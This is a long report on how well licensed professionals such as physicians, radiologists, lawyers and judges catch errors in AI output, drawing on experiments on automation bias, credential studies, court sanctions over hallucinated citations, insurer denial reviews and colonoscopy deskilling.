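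The third possible explanation is fluent text. A chatbot gives its reasons in good prose, and readers may trust the diagnosis because the prose is good. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no direct test of it in the studies it reviewed. A direct test would give every physician the same wrong diagnosis and vary only how well the AI argued for it. In Xu's experiment, plain-language explanations made laypeople more likely to accept wrong diagnoses but did not lower physicians' accuracy.

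An AI's citations may persuade physicians when its prose does not. Chanda's physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of the cited passages supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The passages often covered the right disease or drug but lacked the fact that would settle the question. These numbers are small, though, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's choice, so those who were already convinced may have read the passages more generously.

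People might follow the same wrong advice whether it came from an AI or a colleague. Only an experiment that changes the label and keeps the advice the same can show this. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes one in which people wrote all of the advice and the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy under either label. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a wrong score. The AI label left the experts' corrected marks 22 percent further from the right one when the score was too harsh, but made no detectable difference when it was too lenient. Most of the medical trials have no group that receives the same errors from a human, so some of the effect attributed to automation bias could be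 ordinary deference to a second opinion.

### Students and other professions

Many studies use medical students because they are easier to recruit, but students have not yet passed the screening required for a license. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues paid 257 medical students for correct diagnoses and collected 3,855 decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Xu's team found that students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Neither result should be used as an estimate for licensed reviewers.

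The evidence on judges is much larger in scale but doesn't show how often they accept wrong AI advice. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to receive an AI assistant called JudgeGPT with training in its use, the assistant with only a general course on technology and law, or the general course alone. Courts where more judges had both the assistant and the specific training resolved more cases, about 6.3 percent more at the median level of exposure, and appeals declined slightly.

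That is encouraging about the quality of the rulings, but the researchers planted no errors, so they didn't measure how many the judges caught. Appeals also miss errors that litigants don't notice or lack the means to challenge. The training led judges to make fewer open-ended legal queries, whose answers are harder to verify, and more requests to improve or summarize text. This change leaves judges with fewer errors to catch but doesn't make them better at catching them. Reducing the number of errors may be the more practical goal.

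Even in medicine, the evidence is incomplete. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that nobody has yet run a comparable experiment on sonographers, the specialists who perform ultrasound scans, by giving them deliberately wrong suggestions during live scanning. A rule-maker who applies the figures for physicians to engineers or lawyers is extrapolating, and these professionals can often check a dimension or a citation against a definite source.

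### Do these experiments resemble practice?

A physician might fairly object that no hospital would keep an AI that was wrong half the time. In the Lahore trial, half of the cases in one group had planted errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used 20 brain scans, and the AI raised at least one false alarm on half of them. A well-known mammography experiment first gave radiologists ten correct suggestions to win their trust, then gave wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases.

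The objection is right about the headline numbers. The 14-point loss depends on how many errors the researchers planted, and if only one case in 20 had contained an error, the loss would have been a small fraction of that. But physicians wouldn't necessarily catch more errors in practice. Rarer errors may be harder to catch, because frequent ones keep people suspicious. But experimenters choose errors plausible enough to deceive, and an AI's own errors may be more obvious.

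The rate per wrong output is more useful than the drop in score for applying these results to a clinic. The knee and skin experiments used natural errors at rates of 9 and 12.5 percent, which a working hospital might well see. In both, when the AI was wrong, clinicians gave up an answer they had right without it in about 19 percent of decisions. The close agreement must be partly luck, because the skin experiment was so small. If the same share held for an AI that is wrong in 5 percent of 1,000 cases, clinicians would give up about nine correct answers. They would either catch the other wrong outputs or have got those cases wrong anyway.

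Written cases also differ from real consultations because someone has already picked out the relevant facts, which is much of a physician's work. A real patient can answer another question, have another test or come back next week, and any of these may expose a wrong diagnosis. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomized evidence still comes from static written cases or structured tasks. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue more generally that current evaluations often fail to capture when an AI is useful to clinicians and when it isn't.

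But in other ways the experiments made wrong advice easier to catch than it would be in practice. The Lahore physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes for each case, had no patients waiting, and had taken a course on AI errors. Chanda's physicians could not look anything up, which made their task harder than practice, but they had to assess the cited passages before they could go on. A reviewer with 400 outputs to check in a morning doesn't have time to do that and isn't required to.

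*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that tested whether doctors simply adopted what the chatbot had written about their patients. Researchers compared the notes of doctors who had its help with the notes of doctors who didn't, and could tell them apart only slightly better than chance. The doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot's text wholesale, but the comparison doesn't show what they did when it was wrong. The notes would also look alike if the chatbot was mostly right and the doctors would have reached the same conclusions anyway.

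## Do higher credentials or more experience predict better error-catching?

A hospital choosing which doctors will review an AI's output needs to know whether specialists or veterans catch errors that generalists or beginners would miss, which an average hit rate doesn't show. The Lahore trials were too small to settle this. Three older experiments, published between 2021 and 2024, compared doctors with different amounts of training or experience. They are better evidence about doctors than about current AI, because in two of them no AI produced the advice and in the third the AI gave only probabilities.

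### Radiologists who received wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, the radiologists came to trust a supposed AI before it gave some wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists still graded 45.5 percent of the mammograms correctly, compared with 24.8 percent for the moderately experienced and 19.8 percent for the inexperienced.

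Experience clearly helped, but even the very experienced group was wrong in more than half of the cases where the AI needed correcting. Their accuracy was 82.3 percent when the AI's suggestion was right and about 37 percentage points lower when it was wrong. As in the Lahore trial, this compares bad advice with good advice, not with no advice. When the suggestion was right, the three groups scored between 79.7 and 82.3 percent, so a department head who saw only those cases could not have told the very experienced group from the beginners.

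*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients using written advice, which was wrong for two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI.

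The published figures imply that, on the cases with wrong advice, radiologists still reached the right diagnosis about 50 percent of the time and the other physicians about 38 percent, so the radiologists caught more errors. But wrong advice lowered both groups' accuracy by almost the same amount, about 40 percentage points for the radiologists and 38 for the others. The radiologists caught more errors because they were better at reading X-rays whatever the advice, since they were hardly better at resisting wrong advice. They also rated advice as poorer when they thought an AI had written it, but they were no less likely to follow it.

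About 28 percent of the radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice, and another 28 percent accepted both. Gaube and colleagues conclude that some doctors are consistently susceptible. But each radiologist had only two chances to catch an error, so luck could explain most of this. If every radiologist had the same 50 percent chance of catching an error, 25 percent would catch both and 25 percent would catch neither. Such a noisy measure may also explain why none of the traits the researchers recorded, including years of experience, predicted who was susceptible. Experience did predict the radiologists' overall diagnostic accuracy.

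### Why a larger study found no effect of experience

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, seem to contradict Dratsch. They analyzed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI. The radiologists estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung. A radiologist's error was the distance between this estimate and a reference value, and their gain was the amount by which the AI reduced that error.

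The effect of AI on the radiologists' average errors ranged from an improvement of 1.4 points to a deterioration of 1.3. Without AI, those errors ran from about 6 to 14 points, so the differences were large enough to matter. Perfect prediction of who would benefit would have split the radiologists into a half that improved by 0.47 points on average and a half that got worse by 0.36. The researchers tried to predict this split from years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging, and familiarity with AI tools. The radiologists they expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and the rest by 0.09. The three characteristics did not help predict who would benefit, either separately or together.

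Radiologists' skill without AI did not reliably predict how much they gained from using it either. Weaker readers seemed to benefit more when Yu and colleagues measured skill and gain on the same patients, but the pattern disappeared when they measured skill on one set of patients and gain on another. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a case without AI will probably do better on a second reading whatever the AI contributes, so using the same patients makes weak readers appear to benefit from the AI.

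Both findings can hold because the two teams measured different things. Dratsch's figures isolate the cases where the advice was wrong, while Yu's gain averages over all cases, in most of which the AI was close to right. Suppose that correct advice improves a junior reader's accuracy by 5 points and wrong advice lowers it by 27, while a senior reader gains 3 points and loses 9. If the AI is wrong in 10 percent of cases, the average gain is

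- junior: 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 27 = 1.8 points
- senior: 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 points

With these invented numbers, a study of average gains would find that experience made no difference, while a study of wrong advice would find that it cut the damage by two thirds. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* describes the same pattern. It combines a Taiwanese study, in which the most junior readers gained the most from AI, with Dratsch's study, in which the least experienced were the most easily misled. The pattern has exceptions, since emergency medicine specialists in the pneumothorax study also gained a great deal from AI on subtle cases.

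In Yu's data, AI predictions that were off by more than 80 points increased radiologists' error by nearly 17 points, while predictions within 20 points of the reference value reduced it by 0.7. Only 371 readings involved AI errors of more than 80 points, compared with more than 176,000 in which the AI was within 20. The analysis also pools all the radiologists, so it can't show whether the more experienced ones coped better.

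Yu's result is also about how much the AI changed radiologists' accuracy, not how accurate they were with it. Radiologists who were more accurate alone generally remained more accurate with the AI, so a hospital that wants the fewest errors should still prefer the better reader, even if the AI helps her no more than it helps her colleagues.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In most newer experiments, beginners were the easiest to mislead, but results differ on how well experience protects readers. In the brain-scan experiment by Kim and colleagues, the AI wrongly marked aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on scans that had none. Inexperienced readers judged such scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with the AI's false alarms. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The experiment had only nine readers in all, so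 the last result is limited evidence that extensive experience gives full protection.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents, doctors still training as specialists. The residents read 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI's estimate of cancer risk, and recommended what to do next. When the estimate was wrong, early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 77.3 to 45.3 percent, while advanced residents' accuracy barely changed.

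| Experiment | Reviewers | Correct when advice was right | Correct when advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| | Very experienced | 82% | 46% |
| Gaube and colleagues (calculated) | Internal and emergency physicians | 75% | 38% |
| | Radiologists | 90% | 50% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early-stage residents | 77% | 45% |
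| | Advanced residents | 91% | 89% |

Ten residents resisted wrong advice almost completely when Dratsch's most experienced radiologists could not, and the format may explain the difference. The residents read descriptions of what the images showed, so anyone who knew what the words implied could see that the estimate didn't fit them. Dratsch's radiologists had to find the evidence in the images themselves. The advanced residents had also all completed a rotation in breast imaging, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this recent, specific training from that of seniority. If the rotation made the difference, a hospital would do better to judge reviewers by what they have trained on recently than by how long they have been doctors.

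With images, an AI can also influence where a reader looks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 pilot study in which ten readers used a commercial AI tool. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median share the readers detected fell from 71 percent without the tool to 39 percent with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these cases slightly less often and for slightly less time, though this may not explain the whole drop. Knowing what a tumor looks like doesn't help a reader who passes over it, and ten readers are too few to tell whether experienced readers pass over fewer tumors.

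The broadest summary is *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review by Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026). Of the 17 studies that compared how much AI improved the performance of experts and nonexperts, nine found similar gains for both groups, six found larger gains for nonexperts and two found larger gains for experts. Researchers have seldom tested which group catches more of the AI's errors. Only two studies in the review reported whether experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice, and both found that they were. The review left out studies with fewer than 30 participants, so it excludes Dratsch's study and the small experiments above.

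### When experts overrule good advice

Expertise may also make professionals more likely to override correct AI advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore such advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with members of the public who had never tutored. The public followed wrong advice more often than the tutors did, but they also accepted more of the correct advice and were more accurate overall.

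Whether to prefer the expert therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let *h* and *f* be the hit rate and false override rate, as before. An expert leaves fewer errors than a novice only if

p × (h of expert − h of novice) > (1 − p) × (f of expert − f of novice)

Suppose an expert catches 45 percent of the AI's errors and spoils 5 percent of its correct outputs, while a novice catches 20 percent and spoils 1 percent. The expert then leaves fewer errors than the novice only if the AI's error rate is above about 14 percent. At an error rate of 5 percent, 1,000 outputs contain 50 errors, and there are about 50 after the novice's review and 75 after the expert's.

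If a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrong override, the expert also does better at a 5 percent error rate. Experts would compare better still if they could catch more errors without overruling more good advice, but few studies measure both rates. *EduPanel* (2026) reports both for education experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the errors that researchers had planted and with 10 percent of the AI's correct ratings. If each disagreement had fixed a wrong rating or introduced an error into a correct one, their review would have reduced errors only for an AI that was wrong more than about 18 percent of the time.

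### Doctors overseeing Google's diagnostic AI

Google has tested an arrangement much like the one sign-off rules require. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text but may not give them a diagnosis or personal advice. Instead, it drafts a medical note with a diagnosis and a plan, and a message to the patient. A physician then reviews and edits the draft, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

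Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. For comparison, two groups of clinicians did the AI's job under the same restriction. One group was 20 primary care physicians with a median of 4.5 years of experience. The other was ten nurse practitioners (median eight years) and ten physician assistants (median six years). The overseers were 20 board-certified primary care physicians with a median of 12 years in practice and experience supervising others. They did not know who or what had written each draft.

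An automated grader judged the leading diagnosis correct in 81.7 percent of the AI's cases, 63.3 percent of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants', and 53.3 percent of the junior physicians'. The physicians did worse than the nurse practitioners and physician assistants despite having the higher credential and generally being more confident in their diagnoses and plans. Vedadi and colleagues rightly warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. The physicians had less experience than the other group, and medical schools often teach students to link their questions to a diagnosis, which makes it awkward to interview a patient while withholding one. Still, the result shows that a credential can fail to predict performance when the job changes.

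The effect of the overseers' own edits is more relevant to sign-off. In the AI's 60 cases, independent physicians judged that the edits improved the diagnoses in four and worsened them in 13. The same overseers improved 12 of the junior physicians' cases and ten of the other group's. This pattern would be expected with a better draft, which has fewer errors to fix and more correct content that an edit could spoil. Chance may also explain some of it, since an unusually good draft is more likely to get worse than better after any change.

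The overseers consistently corrected details that the AI had made up, according to the researchers' reading of the edits. They had no training in the task, and some of their changes may have been reasonable even though the judges disagreed with them. Reviewing a draft also took physicians about 40 percent less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study.

All the overseers were experienced primary care physicians, so the experiment can't show whether other reviewers, such as nurse practitioners, junior doctors or specialists, would have done better or worse. The researchers also planted no errors, so they couldn't measure what share of errors the physicians caught. Giving the same 60 AI drafts to several kinds of reviewer would have tested whether the credential mattered, without new consultations.

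### What exams and licenses predict without AI

There is fairly good evidence that exam scores help show which professionals practice well without AI, even if credentials are a doubtful guide to who can check one. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, linked the scores of 1,744 Pennsylvania physicians on the US medical licensing exam to the records of 150,907 hospital patients with conditions such as pneumonia and stroke. Scoring one standard deviation higher was associated with 6 percent lower odds of a patient dying in the hospital (95 percent confidence interval 1 to 11 percent). About 2.7 percent of patients died, so this is roughly 1.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

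The exam for certification in internal medicine gives similar results. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, who treat hospital inpatients. Higher exam scores were associated with fewer deaths and readmissions, but better evaluations at the end of residency were not, according to ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024). In a later study of more than 4,000 hospitalists, ABIM reports that patients of doctors in the top quarter on its continuing knowledge test had 8 percent lower seven-day mortality than patients of those in the bottom quarter. ABIM sells these exams, and Abulela's team works for the organization that helps run the licensing exam, so both have an interest in the result. The studies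 are also observational, and better hospitals may attract doctors with better scores, although Abulela's analysis accounts for differences between hospitals.

A sign-off rule, however, requires only that the reviewer hold the credential, whatever their exam score. Every physician in Abulela's data had qualified to practice, including those with the lowest scores. Board certification made no significant difference in that analysis after accounting for exam scores and other characteristics, and patients of foreign medical school graduates had 17 percent lower odds of dying. Older research on certification is mixed. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* describes a study of 101,251 Medicare heart attack patients in which board-certified doctors followed recommended care more often, but their patients were no more likely to survive. Another study it covers did find lower mortality.

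Doctors with the same credential can differ widely in skill, yet a rule that requires a licensed physician would accept any of them. The economists David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu showed in 2022 that skill varies among radiologists who diagnose pneumonia in the US veterans' health system. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, which would not happen if they differed only in how cautious they were. The economists estimated that differences in skill could explain 39 percent of the variation in the radiologists' decisions.

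Researchers have studied the broader question of whether requiring a license improves a service at all, usually by comparing places with stricter and looser rules. Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle found that stricter state licensing of dentists raised prices but did not improve the dental health of new US Air Force recruits. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two of 12 studies. There is also evidence that licensing helps, particularly from times when training was poor. Mark Anderson and colleagues estimated that when American states began to license midwives in the early twentieth century, licensing reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7 percent.

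The closest parallel to AI oversight is research on nurse practitioners, whom some states allow to work without a physician's supervision. Kleiner and colleagues found in 2016 that looser rules lowered the price of a child's checkup and had no detectable effect on infant mortality or malpractice premiums. Infant mortality is a crude measure of the quality of checkups, so small losses in quality could have gone unnoticed. Most of this research also compares stricter and looser rules for trained people, so it gives no reason to think that someone with no medical training could do a physician's work.

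### Average skill and a particular machine's errors

Even a credential that predicts good practice can be a poor guide to who will catch a given machine's errors. A doctor's overall accuracy on the cases an AI handles can be split into two parts:

overall accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy where the AI is right + p × accuracy where the AI is wrong

If the AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases, a physician's accuracy on those cases has very little effect on their overall score. Suppose two physicians do equally well on the cases the AI gets right, but on the cases it gets wrong, one is correct 70 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. Their overall accuracy differs by only 2.5 points. In an exam with 200 such cases, that is five questions, about as much as an ordinary candidate's score would vary by luck. If the AI is wrong in 1 percent of cases, the difference shrinks to one question. So an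 exam that ranks doctors sensibly for treating patients can still be almost useless for identifying which of them could correct this AI.

This calculation leaves out how the AI's advice influences the physician, and no licensing exam tests how well physicians resist that influence. Their checking habits can also change with routine use of the AI, long after the exam.

Training still matters. The advanced residents and the radiologists in the table caught more errors than the less trained people they were compared with. Credentials seem most useful for excluding people who could not recognize an error at all, and much less useful for choosing among the rest.

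For that choice, Yu and colleagues recommend measuring each radiologist's response to the AI directly, on cases that resemble the hospital's own patients. With 100 AI errors in the test, a hospital could estimate the share a reviewer catches to within about 10 percentage points. Collecting that many from ordinary work would take 2,000 outputs per reviewer if the AI had a 5 percent error rate, and someone would have to find out which 100 were wrong. It would be far easier to collect known errors once and show every reviewer the same set, mixed with enough correct outputs to measure how often reviewers override the AI when it is right.

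## What happens when checking AI becomes routine work?

A hospital that tests reviewers on known errors learns what they can catch when they know they are being tested. In routine work, they have other things to do, and nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong. Records from practice therefore consist mostly of errors that a licensed person missed and someone else noticed later. They leave out the errors that reviewers caught, so they can't be used to calculate what share of errors reviewers catch. They can still show how a failure happened, and court rulings give the most detail because judges publish their reasons.

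### How an invented case gets past a lawyer

Language models sometimes cite court decisions that don't exist or quote sentences that no judge wrote. Lawyers call these errors hallucinations. An invented case has plausible party names, a court, a year and a page number, so a reader can't tell from the citation alone that it's fake. A lawyer may edit the argument around it and sign the document, assuming that someone has looked the case up or will. The opposing lawyer has every reason to look it up, and can't find it.

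Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, gave his own attorney three cases that Google's Bard chatbot had made up, and the attorney put them in a court filing. A New York judge decided the matter in March 2024. According to Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who keeps a public database of such decisions, Cohen and his attorneys had misunderstood who was responsible for checking the cases.

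Having more lawyers sign a filing doesn't necessarily mean it gets checked. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers for one company had broken Rule 11, which governs what a signature on a filing certifies, by signing papers with invented and misrepresented authority. If each of the five had independently checked the citations half the time, all five would have skipped the check in only about one filing in 32. Lawyers who each rely on a colleague to check will all skip it much more often. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case with three lawyers at fault. The judge sanctioned two of them but not the third, who said he had received the brief at the last minute.

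### What the database counts

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026. Usually, a court had found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, though some cases involve unconfirmed AI use.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analyzed an October 12 download of the database, which contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587 (about 39 percent). The split was about the same in June, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases. Where the database records a sum of money, the median is $3,000.

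The American cases don't show whether a law license protects against this kind of error. Most involve people without one, but nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group makes. If both groups make the same number, lawyers get caught about two thirds as often per filing as people representing themselves. If lawyers make four times as many, they get caught about one sixth as often. Even the second figure wouldn't show that legal training made the difference, because lawyers also have subscriptions to case databases and staff to search them. Lee (2026) classes 64 percent of the entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* as people without a lawyer and 18 percent as lawyers or their firms, and warns against reading the figures as comparative error rates.

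The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Some of this decline may disappear as Charlotin finds older decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between October 12 and Robert's article of November 23, but the article lists only 117 for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the added cases must come from earlier quarters.

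Charlotin doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem overall, and he attributes most of the decline to better AI. If he is right about the cause, lawyers may be checking no more carefully than before, but missing fewer errors because the AI makes fewer.

A proper count of errors would start with all filings, including those that nobody challenged. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) did this kind of count for science. It audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone pointed to works that don't exist. Preprint moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of these. Scientists aren't licensed and no opponent searches their footnotes for mistakes, so the result is weak evidence of lawyers' error rates. But it shows that an audit can find many errors that ordinary review missed, and legal citations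 should be about as easy to audit.

### A sanction in Delaware

Richard Rollo, a lawyer at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger, was well prepared to oversee an AI. He chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, had completed several courses on AI ethics and led training for colleagues. Brinsa recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that Rollo was running a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, and used it to help draft and condense arguments for *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees. He gave the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself.

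The cases in the brief were real, but some of the quotations and legal claims attributed to them were not. The other side told the court about the errors in January 2026. The next day, Rollo's side admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a correction, which removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Lawyers in an Oregon case had similarly deleted invented cases while keeping the statements of law that rested on them. According to Vaquill, the judge in that case called it a coverup.

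The Delaware judge, Lori Will, ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself. She found that he had not taken enough care, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. She spared the firm, which had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. She saw no point in sending Rollo to a course on AI ethics because he had already taken several.

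The firm had nearly everything the American Bar Association's ethics opinion calls for: a policy, training and a lawyer who understood the tool. Yet nobody compared every quotation with the decision it came from, or if someone did, the brief went out with the errors anyway. The case doesn't show how many bad citations the junior attorney and the paralegal removed from this brief or from others. A firm whose checks caught 95 of every 100 errors could still end up in court over the ones it missed.

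### Judges who withdrew their rulings

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, each issued a ruling with AI errors in it and withdrew it after litigants complained, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Between them, the rulings misquoted state law, referred to people who had no part in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

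Neals (2025) wrote to the federal courts' administrative office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of his chambers. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft an order. Both judges normally put drafts through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, and both said an early draft had gone out without this review. Wingate called this "a lapse in human oversight". But both judges had signed the rulings, according to The Washington Times (2025), and neither explained in his letter how an unreviewed draft came to be signed.

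The letters are the judges' own accounts. They don't include a count of the AI errors that normal review had caught before, and errors in other decisions may have gone unnoticed. Neals's ruling stood for about three weeks before defense counsel wrote to point out the mistakes. Senator Charles Grassley, whose inquiry prompted the letters, said in a speech reproduced by Capitol Releases that both cases involved sophisticated parties with money and legal talent. A prisoner representing himself might never have found out that the judge's quotations were false.

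Judge Neals responded by putting his ban on AI in writing and strengthening his chambers' review. Judge Wingate now has a second law clerk independently review each draft, and his staff print every cited case and attach it to the final version. Printing the cases seems more useful because staff can't print a case that doesn't exist, and the printouts are evidence that someone looked for the cases.

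### Lack of skill or failure to look?

A secretary or a piece of software can check whether a case exists by searching a database for its name or number. Checking a quotation takes longer but needs no more legal training. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a lawyer who filed police testimony that ChatGPT had invented. Anyone with the trial transcript could have discovered that the testimony was invented.

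It can take legal skill to judge whether a decision supports the argument that cites it. A lawyer has to separate what the court decided from what it said in passing, and know whether a later court changed the rule. But many of the misrepresentations in Charlotin's database are crude. In 2024, a federal appeals court dismissed an appeal whose opening brief cited two nonexistent cases and badly misdescribed about a dozen real ones. The brief cited some of the real cases to support claims about removing children from their parents, though those cases had nothing to do with that subject.

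The known incidents mostly point to lawyers not checking the AI's work, but they are a biased sample. An opponent can easily expose an invented case, but both the opponent and the judge may miss a subtle misreading of a real one. Errors that take skill to catch are the least likely to enter the database, so it may greatly undercount them. If better AI invents fewer cases but still misreads real ones, legal skill will matter more than it has so far.

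Some lawyers keep failing to check their citations even after a warning. Ars Technica's *Lawyer sets new standard for abuse of AI; judge tosses case* (2026) describes a New York judge who ended a case in February 2026 because a lawyer kept responding to requests to correct his filings with documents that contained more fake citations. Lawyers also can't rely on professional products to prevent such errors. ChatGPT is the most common tool in the database entries that name one, but 30 to 40 of the lawyers' cases involve products sold to lawyers.

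### The time physicians spend on a denial

Insurers' reviews produce much less public evidence than court filings. The best-known figure for how long physicians spend on them is still ProPublica's from 2023, which was 1.2 seconds per denial at Cigna. At that rate, physicians spent about 100 hours on 300,000 denials over two months. At six minutes each, the same denials would have taken 30,000 hours, which is nearly 90 physicians working full time for those two months.

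At an average of 1.2 seconds per case, very little reading could have taken place. An average from a batch process doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular patient, and some of the denials may have needed no medical judgment. The figure also doesn't show how many denials were wrong.

Later lawsuits have mostly produced allegations rather than measurements. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of a class action over Cigna's system go forward. A month earlier, a judge in Minnesota had let some claims proceed against UnitedHealth, whose software predicts how long elderly patients will need care after leaving the hospital. The patients' families allege that more than 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. Neither judge had yet decided whether the allegations were true.

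The 90 percent covers only denials that patients appealed, so it isn't the software's error rate, though people often quote it as one. Patients with good grounds are probably more likely to appeal, which would make wrong denials overrepresented. Figures for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, have the same limitation. The health policy organization KFF found that patients appealed about 12 percent of refused requests for advance approval in 2023, and that insurers at least partly reversed about 82 percent of those. If every denial that nobody appealed was correct, about 10 percent of all denials were wrong. If the rest resembled the appealed ones, about 82 percent were wrong. The true share could be anywhere between the two.

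The inspector general of the US health department had physicians re-examine a random sample of 250 refusals of advance approval that Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. The office's 2022 report estimated that 13 percent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Medicare already required a physician or other suitable professional to review such refusals, so these mistakes had got past a qualified reviewer. Some resulted from insurers' own stricter criteria, which a careful reviewer might have applied faithfully. The audit predates the current software, and it didn't count the wrong refusals that reviewers had stopped.

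A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, as the company automated more of its reviews. These rates don't show how many of the denials were wrong or how long anyone spent on them. An insurer could probably measure the time easily, since its system can record when a physician opens a file and when she signs it.

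### Doctors who stopped finding as many growths

Even a reviewer with enough time may lose skill at the task after coming to rely on a machine for part of it. This is called deskilling. The best-known evidence of it in medicine comes from a Polish study that Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large intestine for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Douglas Corley and colleagues found in 2014 that each additional percentage point in this rate was associated with a 3 percent lower risk of the patient developing colorectal cancer before the next examination was due.

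At the end of 2021, four Polish centers began using AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. After that, the date of the examination determined whether a patient's doctor had the AI. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

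Before they began using AI routinely, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterward, they found them in 145 of 648 patients examined without AI (22.4 percent). The drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If routine use of AI caused the drop, doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about 60 of every 1,000 patients they examined without it.

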